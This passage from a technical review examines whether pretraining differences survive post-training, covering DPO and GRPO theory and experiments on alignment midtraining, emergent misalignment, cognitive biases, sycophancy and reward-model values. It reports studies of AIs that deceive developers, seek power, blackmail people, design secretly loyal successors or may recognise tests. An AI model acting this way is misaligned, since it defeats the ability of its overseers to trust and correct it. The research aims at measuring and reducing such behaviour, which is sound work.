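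$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\left\{\frac{\log M(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log M(c \log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where the target is the data distribution, $c$ is a constant, $\inf$ means the smallest value over all choices of $\varepsilon$, and $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger sampling budget tolerates larger errors in the model's probabilities. The second allows for rare responses that the training examples may have missed altogether.

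The theorem explains why next-token prediction can prepare a model for post-training better than its loss suggests. An older kind of bound depends on the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model, which tends to grow with the length of the response. The new bound has no explicit term for length. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ coverage predicted Best-of-N success better than the divergence did.

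This makes the claim that post-training depends on pretraining more definite, but it covers only part of alignment. The theorem measures coverage of the pretraining data, and Chen and colleagues assume that those data already include good responses to the task. They see little hope for next-token prediction if the data do not. They also say that the role of coverage in methods such as GRPO is less well understood, though some form of it is thought to be necessary. Coverage is unlikely to be the obstacle to correcting an ordinary social bias, since even model A gives the fair answer one time in five. It could matter more for conduct that people rarely describe in writing.

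### Where the formula stops applying

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so changing one probability changes others. They construct an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter that raises the first answer's probability whenever it lowers the second's. If most of the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, even though the second has the highest reward. The average reward then falls below its level before training, even with unlimited comparisons drawn exactly from the Bradley-Terry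 model.

Ordinary RLHF is also approximate. Its usual algorithm, PPO, improves the policy step by step from sampled responses, and developers stop it after a limited time. DPO further assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that when they do not, DPO and RLHF may arrive at very different policies.

Rafailov and colleagues use the model from the end of SFT as the reference model, so the formula preserves that model's log-odds and not those of the base model. SFT has no penalty for moving away from the base model. With unlimited examples and a perfectly flexible model, its optimum is the distribution of the example responses, so two base models trained on the same examples would end up identical. Differences survive SFT only because the examples, the training time or the network is limited. In a pipeline like that of Olmo 3,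 where SFT comes first, the difference that preference optimisation preserves may already be much smaller than the difference between the base models.

Some developers run preference optimisation in several rounds and reset the reference model to the latest policy each time. Three rounds, each with a reward difference of 0.139, would reduce model A's biased answers from 80% to 50%, then 20%, then 5.9%, and model B's from 50% to 1.5% overall. The log-odds gap between the models remains in this ideal case, but the penalty no longer keeps either model close to its starting point.

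GRPO follows a different formula even when it includes a penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, trace the difference to two features: the method divides rewards by their spread within each group, and its penalty effectively measures the divergence in the opposite direction. For a question with two answers and very large groups, they show that the better answer ends with a probability of at least

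$$\frac{1}{1 + \beta^2}$$

however unlikely it was in the reference model, as long as its probability was not zero. At $\beta = 0.04$, the floor is 99.84%. Putting models A and B into their full formula gives about 0.10% and 0.04% biased answers, and A's odds are now about 2.6 times B's instead of four times. Only the ranking of the two rewards matters, so a slight advantage has the same effect as a large one. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty and leaving out the division by the spread restores a result like that of RLHF.

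Many developers now leave out the penalty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, lists $\beta = 0$ as the default and describes this as common practice. This setting removes the reference model from the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximising expected reward is enough to push a model towards a small set of outcomes. Under idealised training, the log-probability ratio between two outcomes changes linearly over time. If the rate of change depends only on the rewards, two models trained for the same time keep their original difference in this ratio, and stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. With longer training, the reward increasingly determines the result, which also leaves more room for unwanted tendencies such as seeking reward for its own sake.

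The formula also cannot predict how training generalises between prompts, because it treats each prompt separately. A model that stored separate probabilities for every prompt would answer any prompt missing from training exactly as the reference model does. Real networks share weights between prompts, so safety training on a few thousand questions can improve answers to millions of others, but it can also spread unwanted changes. Only experiments can show how far either effect reaches, and so whether a correction carries over to unfamiliar situations.

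### Probabilities and representations

The derivation describes only the probabilities of responses, not the model's activations, so it cannot show whether a model that has stopped giving biased answers still encodes the bias.

A small KL divergence also does not guarantee that two models have similar internal representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors from which a model computes its final output probabilities. If two models have exactly the same output distributions, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, these vectors must match up to a linear transformation. This guarantee does not extend to models whose distributions are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose vectors are not related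 by any linear transformation. They also found substantial differences between the representations of image classifiers that performed about equally well.

Their theorem shows what is possible for two models in general. An assistant starts from its reference model's weights, so the two models' representations may well stay closer than those in the constructed pairs. But the penalty does not require the representations to stay close, and a model can change its answers substantially while most of its internal associations stay the same.

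## Do differences in pretraining data survive identical post-training?

In theory, differences between two models still matter after preference optimisation mainly where the training signal is weak. In controlled experiments, differences in pretraining often survive identical post-training, though they are usually weakened. A few post-training examples that address the same behaviour can outweigh them.

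### What four models read about AI

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether writing about AI can be self-fulfilling. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict this text might behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The team's four main 6.9-billion-parameter models learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, but the text about AI differed:

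- Unfiltered: ordinary web text, with whatever it happens to contain about AI.
- Filtered: the same text without the documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. Other documents from the same collection took their place.
- Misalignment added: the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI chooses a harmful or deceptive action.
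- Alignment added: the ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which an AI faces such a choice and acts well.

The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The team asked every question in eight formats, including both answer orders. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated synthetic documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 per question in each version. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends to new situations.

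The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned documents raised the rate only on the questions they matched. The aligned documents lowered it by 36 points on those questions and by 34 points on the held-out ones, far more than filtering did. But the filter removed a lot of ordinary technical writing along with the stories about dangerous AI, because technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" triggered it most often.

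The held-out questions are new, but they pose the same kind of dilemma in the same two-choice form. Midtraining instead on fiction with kind and reliable AI characters reduced misalignment much less. The team suggests that the main documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test. The base models also had similar scores on a "Big Five" personality questionnaire. The documents therefore seem to have changed the alignment prior for one kind of decision much more than they changed the models' general character.

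### The same post-training for all four

Next, all four models went through the SFT and DPO stages of the Olmo 3 recipe, with about 2.15 million conversations and 260,000 preference pairs. The team then repeated the test with several system prompts, the standing instructions that an assistant receives before a conversation. One of them told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. These are the rates of misaligned choices after post-training:

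| Pretraining data | Matching questions, no system prompt | Matching questions, "helpful, honest, harmless" | Held-out questions, no system prompt | Held-out questions, "helpful, honest, harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 33.5% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 27.7% | 24.6% | 23.1% |
| Misalignment added | 26.9% | 20.9% | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Alignment added | 13.2% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

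After identical post-training, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time with the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, compared with 9% for the model with alignment added. The difference was smaller than before post-training, when the unfiltered model's odds of a misaligned choice were about eight times the other model's. Afterwards they were about five times as high, both with this prompt and with one that only told the model it was an AI assistant.

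The gap also lasted, and the rates hardly changed, when the team trained the finished models on another 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. They saw no sign of elasticity, a tendency to return to behaviour learned in pretraining.

Unexpectedly, the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21% against 34% with the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may lead a model to represent it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to target. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which found such an effect.

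This explanation cannot be complete. When the team added misaligned documents only during midtraining or only at the end of base-model training, the models finished at 42% and 43%, well above the unfiltered model. The original model also became much less misaligned at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data had not changed. The team could not explain this drop. They trained each version only once, at about $35,000 per model, so chance differences between runs may account for some of these results.

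Unexpectedly, the best model also got slightly worse. Its rate on the matching questions rose from 9.2% before post-training to 13.2% afterwards without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject. Their synthetic documents are about an AI that deceives its developers or seeks power, whereas the safety examples in post-training mostly teach the model to refuse users who ask for dangerous or toxic material.

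The mismatch also limits what can be concluded from the main result, because post-training that seldom addresses the tested behaviour is less likely to remove pretraining differences. The unfiltered model improved by only about ten points. Post-training did push in a clear direction on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate others, and there it removed most of the difference between the base models.

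Models can also score low on this test without special pretraining documents. The team gave the same questions to Olmo 3 and its predecessor, Olmo 2, in versions with about 7 billion parameters. Without a system prompt, Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action 17% of the time and Olmo 3 chose it 15% of the time, close to the 13% for the model with alignment added. With the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, Olmo 2's rate was 8%, slightly below that model's 9%. The Olmo models differ from the experimental ones in many other ways, including much more pretraining text for Olmo 3, so the comparison does not show what caused the similar scores.

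Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is a simple test. Their models were too weak for long tasks with tools, where misaligned behaviour would matter more. They also left out reinforcement learning.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI addressed some of these gaps in March 2026 by testing a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. Researchers midtrained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI and a second on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems. They omitted safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

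OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the three models scored in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, though the gaps between them were smaller than before and every model's alignment score was much higher. The order did not hold on other tests. The two midtrained models scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. On the sixth, the model midtrained on aligned documents was less willing to blackmail someone, but on the seventh, a broad test of concern for human well-being, the model midtrained on misaligned documents did better. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

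Both midtrained models did at least as well as the third model on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. That could also help explain why the misaligned documents in the earlier experiment led to a better assistant. The midtrained models might instead have become better at recognising tests, a possibility the researchers did not control for. They also note that 340 million tokens of such documents may have been too few.

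Whether a pretraining difference survives post-training may depend on whether the post-training examples fit more than one principle. Examples of good behaviour often do, so Anthropic has proposed "model spec midtraining", in which the developer first trains the model on documents that explain the intended principles and the reasons for them. The hope is that the model will then learn those principles from the examples.

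Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this hope on models with up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and others read about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Both groups were then trained on the same 8,192 sample assignments, in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. The researchers then gave the models new cases in which the two rules required different crews.

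Midtraining determined which rule the largest model followed. The version that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of cases, and the version that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The researchers then replaced 164 of the sample assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule, and this change outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. The charter version then followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

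The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, but the mathematics of preference optimisation would suggest a similar result if ambiguous examples are treated like equal rewards.

Training on the contradictory examples changed the charter version's decisions much more than its conversation. Its answers still described the charter correctly and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before. An evaluator who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change in its decisions.

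Baines and colleagues also tested rules that no later example demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, but the sample assignments for this test demonstrated only five. Midtraining on the charter raised the share of correct decisions on the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The effect was weaker when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

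The training method mattered too. In a separate model that answered without writing out its reasoning, the charter version was 34 points more likely than a control model to follow the charter after SFT on the ambiguous assignments. After GRPO instead of SFT, the difference was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and expect leading companies to have better methods. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got more encouraging results. They found that training on documents about the company's constitution for Claude improved models' behavior on agentic tests that the training had not covered, and that the improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning.

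### When pretraining interventions work best

Researchers have tried to build preferences into pretraining since at least 2023, when Korbak and colleagues published *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an early study in which this approach led to less toxic text than fine-tuning did, in models with about 100 million parameters. Researchers have since studied when in pretraining such a change has the most lasting effect.

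Tice and colleagues compared three ways of adding their aligned documents: throughout base-model training, only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage at the end. The last two used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the first. The table shows misaligned choices on the matching questions.

| When the model read the aligned documents | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, harmless" |
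|---|---|---|---|
| Never (unfiltered) | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Documents added late changed the base model most, but post-training removed more of their effect. Midtraining alone still produced about four fifths of the improvement from adding documents throughout with the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, and about half without a system prompt. The extra stage at the end produced nearly the full improvement in both cases, so a developer could apply the method to a finished base model.

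Sam and colleagues studied a different aim, the refusal of harmful requests, by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, added conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and in some versions marked harmful text with a special tag. They introduced this data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, they trained the models only on text that a filter had classified as safe.

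Before instruction tuning, the models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe. All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. With ordinary text generation, the safest assistants were those whose intervention had begun after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The researchers then trained the assistants further on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training. After this, the assistants whose intervention had begun at about 20% did best.

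When the researchers used the tags during generation, the best time to intervene changed to the beginning. Their search method, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations and drops those to which the model assigns the highest probability of the harmful tag. With early intervention, a probe on the model's final layer could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly, especially when the training data had included tags.

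Sam and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it learns about safety, whereas tags become more reliable the longer the model trains with them. Starting earlier also means more safety data, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. But more data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity cannot explain the whole pattern.

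Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled for quantity directly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They used another model to add short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment was an evaluation of the preceding text against a written constitution, in the voice of the assistant they wanted. The researchers trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the comments only during midtraining, but used the same set of tokens for both. Identical post-training then taught both models to answer users in the voice of the comments.

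The model trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution better. It also chose fewer risky actions in a set of moral dilemmas that the training did not target, and it ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values. Adding the comments only in midtraining had no such effect on dilemmas or values, but it was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick it into helping with harmful requests.

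On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. This suggests that early intervention may matter more in larger training runs, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gains shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the voice used in pretraining.

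These findings are compatible with the success of late documents in Tice and colleagues' work. Those documents described situations much like the ones in the test questions, and a model may learn such situations quickly. The moral dilemmas required the model to apply general principles to situations that its training text had not described, which may take longer training on more kinds of text.

### Safe text can still teach unsafe behaviour

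Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that cleaning the pretraining data is not enough to remove an unwanted tendency, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. They demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. For example, a model might read that a certain drug leads to heart failure, which is useful for a patient to know. It may then be able to name that drug when someone asks how to cause heart failure in another person.

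The researchers removed every text that went from a harmful effect back to its cause. After post-training, the model refused direct requests for such information. But when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer, the model completed it in 31% of cases. After further training on harmless material, it gave harmful answers in 43%. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought both figures close to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

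Their alternative was to train the model to check its own output. They divided the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to insert a verdict after each one. Unsafe segments also received a category, such as violence, and a marker that ends the text. The post-training examples contained similar verdicts, so the finished assistant judged its own answer as it wrote and could stop after an unsafe passage. In the artificial world, this reduced the two attack figures to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%.

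Li and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared a model trained on the verdicts in both stages with one trained on them only in post-training. The first detected 91% of unsafe responses and the second 80%, although the first also raised slightly more false alarms. Both still gave verdicts after further training on mathematics. When attackers trained them on harmful answers, the second soon stopped giving verdicts, while the first was much more robust.

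That robustness required the developer to mix about 30 of the original post-training examples into any new training data and to prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these measures, the success rate of attacks after harmful training rose from 7% to 79.5%. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can omit both measures, so the longer practice in pretraining did not protect a freely available model.

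### How far a later fault spreads

Pretraining might also affect an assistant in ways that appear only after further training. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Two models that give equally good answers after alignment could still differ in how broadly they would misbehave after this kind of fine-tuning.

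Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this in an artificial language, where they could control all the training data. Every task had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily labeled one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained small models on different proportions of the two, aligned them all by training on the aligned answer, and then trained them on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. They measured how far misalignment spread by how much more often each model gave the misaligned answer to the same task in other domains than it had before this last step.

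On the easiest task, pretraining made little difference. The increase stayed between 15% and 18% as the share of misaligned answers in the relevant pretraining data went from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, the increase grew from about 7% to 15% over the same range. Part of that growth could be because the model had learned the bad examples more thoroughly. But the spread also grew relative to the fault in the original domain, from 20% to 37% of it.

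Alignment training had therefore not removed a difference that became visible only after more training. The result comes from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, and its "misaligned" answers had no harmful meaning. At the upper end of the range, the model had also never seen an aligned answer during pretraining, which is unlikely with real text.

In models trained on ordinary language, pretraining that favors alignment has so far given no comparable protection against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned, and the model pretrained on text about aligned AI lost its advantage, with no pretraining mix giving consistently better results than the others.

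The base model may still influence how a fine-tuned model answers individual questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored pretrained models and their narrowly fine-tuned descendants for harmlessness on the same questions. On the two larger question sets, the average correlation between the scores was about 0.3, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50%. However, almost any model may give harmful answers to some questions, so these correlations do not establish that pretraining caused the pattern in the fine-tuned models' scores.

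## Which traits stay with the base model when the post-training data is swapped?

Few researchers can afford to build several base models that differ only in their pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did. A cheaper design takes two existing base models and trains each one separately on two post-training datasets, which produces four models. If a trait appears in both versions of one base model and in neither version of the other, it comes mainly from the base model. If it appears in both models trained on one dataset and in neither of the others, it comes mainly from that dataset. If it appears in only one of the four models, neither source explains it alone.

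### Swapping instruction data between OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) called this design cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* and used it to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Earlier work had found such biases to be stronger in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, so the instruction data was an obvious possible cause.

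The two base models were OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had made their assistant with Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants. Google had made Flan-T5 with Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language-processing tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed between runs. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

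Thirty of the tests came from an existing benchmark built around decisions at work. In the anchoring test, the model plays a quality manager who must decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. The control version simply asks for a percentage. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, and then asks for the percentage. If $a_1$ is the control answer and $a_2$ the treatment answer, the score is

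$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that the shift expected from people comes out positive. For anchoring, that means $k = -1$. A model that answered 50% without the anchor and 70% with it would score 20/70, or about 0.29. The benchmark has 1,000 such tests for each bias, and the researchers treat an average between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

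These are the average scores over three seeds for five of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect, belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and anchoring stay with the base model, while loss aversion depends on the post-training dataset. Information bias, which is seeking information that cannot affect a decision, is strong only when T5 is trained on Flan.

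To compare models on all 32 scores at once, the researchers put each model's scores into a list, called a bias vector, and grouped the vectors either by base model or by instruction data. They judged each grouping by its silhouette score. For one model, this is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

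Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. When each model was represented by a separate score for each scenario, about 6,000 numbers per model, grouping by base model scored 0.066 and grouping by instruction data 0.034. An algorithm sorted these longer vectors into two groups with no information about how the models were trained, and the groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

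The base model matters more than the instruction data, but the groups overlap heavily. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. A rough calculation from the published averages attributes about 45% of the variation among the four combinations to the base model, 30% to the instruction data, and 25% to the particular pairing. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments, which seems too strong given these numbers.

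Chance also accounts for some of the variation. The standard deviation of a bias score across the three seeds averaged between 0.08 and 0.13, depending on the combination. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring its own group in the three runs. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages still correlated only moderately with the scores of the original assistants, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In more than a third of cases, the direction of bias given by a majority vote of the three seeds differed from the original assistant's.

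### Base model or pretraining data?

The experiment can trace these biases to the base model but not to its pretraining data, although the study's title attributes them to pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in much more than the text they learned from. T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion. It uses separate parts of its network to read input and write answers, whereas OLMo uses a single network for both. T5 also learned mainly by filling gaps in passages instead of continuing them. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to an anchor or a change of wording. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one architecture on different texts but ruled it out as too expensive.

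A second comparison used Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have similar architectures and sizes. Other groups had already fine-tuned both on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping six of these assistants by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, against 0.014 for grouping by data. This makes it less likely that T5's unusual design explains the main result. However, six models is a very small sample, and no significant result is reported for it. All three Mistral assistants came from the same group of developers, and the Llama assistants came from two others, so differences in training recipes could look like differences between base models.

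The main experiment may also have understated the influence of the instruction data. To save computing, the researchers trained LoRA adapters and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The resulting models recovered at least 85% of the original assistants' gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but did not always reproduce their biases. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.86 for status quo bias and 0.50 for belief bias, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19 and 0.10.

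A bias that follows the base model may still not appear until after post-training. On belief bias, the untuned OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03), while their original assistants scored −0.32 and 0.50. The swap shows that the direction of the bias depends on the base model, although comparing each base model only with its own assistant would suggest that the bias began in post-training. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. A swap cannot distinguish this from the possibility that the two base models have no such bias and learn different things from the same examples.

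### Opinions follow the examples more closely

In a similar experiment on political and social opinions, the fine-tuning data had much more influence. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

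The datasets have different leanings, although their creators meant them only to teach models to follow instructions. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The models picked up these leanings early in training. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised it by only one point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Both model families showed the same contrast between the datasets.

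The results probably differ partly because a fine-tuning example can show an opinion directly, whereas anchoring appears only in the difference between answers to two versions of a question. Few instruction examples would teach a model to avoid anchoring. If so, the base model would have most influence over behaviour that the post-training examples leave open, as it did when Baines and colleagues trained models on assignments that fitted two different rules. This remains a hypothesis because the two studies also used different models and amounts of training.

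Preference data can also fail to determine a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation on two popular datasets hardly changed the opinions SFT had established, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO strongly reinforced an opinion the model already tended to express, but moved the model only partway towards the opposite opinion. PPO still changed opinions little unless the researchers weakened the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

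The post-training data and the starting model can also both affect the same trait. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the balance between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, somebody asks how a cake tasted, and the model must choose a reply that fits the speaker's private rating of one to five stars. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gives to being informative and to making the listener feel good. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, with both DPO and PPO.

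Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, whichever dataset or method the researchers used. As expected, both models still became more informative when trained on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, and kinder when trained on a dataset that emphasises harmlessness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge. However, both had already been through their developers' post-training, so the lasting difference may have begun there rather than in pretraining.

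A base model can also determine how strong a trait is without determining where it appears. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence, across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. Each test inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. Most models already gave in before post-training, and post-training typically changed the average rate by about 11 percentage points in either direction. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose sharply when midtraining introduced instruction data, so a tendency that exists before post-training does not necessarily come from ordinary web text.

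Which questions a model gave in on depended much more on its post-training. For example, Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but they responded differently to a story about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, Hermes-3's probability of abandoning it rose from 12% to 94%, while the Meta assistant's rose only from 49% to 60%.

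Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions would make a finished assistant yield to pressure, after accounting for verdicts that a model tends to change even without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint from its own DPO stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while the best alternative assistant from the same base model removed 19%. A developer who compared average rates of yielding would see a tendency that mostly predates post-training, and could miss that two assistants from the same base model yield on different questions.

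The average depends on the test. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports that base models almost never followed misleading cues in the prompts, such as a suggested answer.

### Reward models carry values too

In preference optimisation, a base model can also influence the training signal, because reward models start out as language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests whether the language model's values carry over into the reward model's scores. It studies ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

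The test grew out of an earlier study in which reward models scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest.

For the larger study, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard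 deviation (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43).

The preferences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the reward models were not simply giving high scores to familiar words. Preferences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values. The Llama-based models also leaned towards agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

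The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves. They compared how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each word as an answer, and both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed the pattern. They then compared instruction-tuned models across the whole vocabulary by giving each token the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

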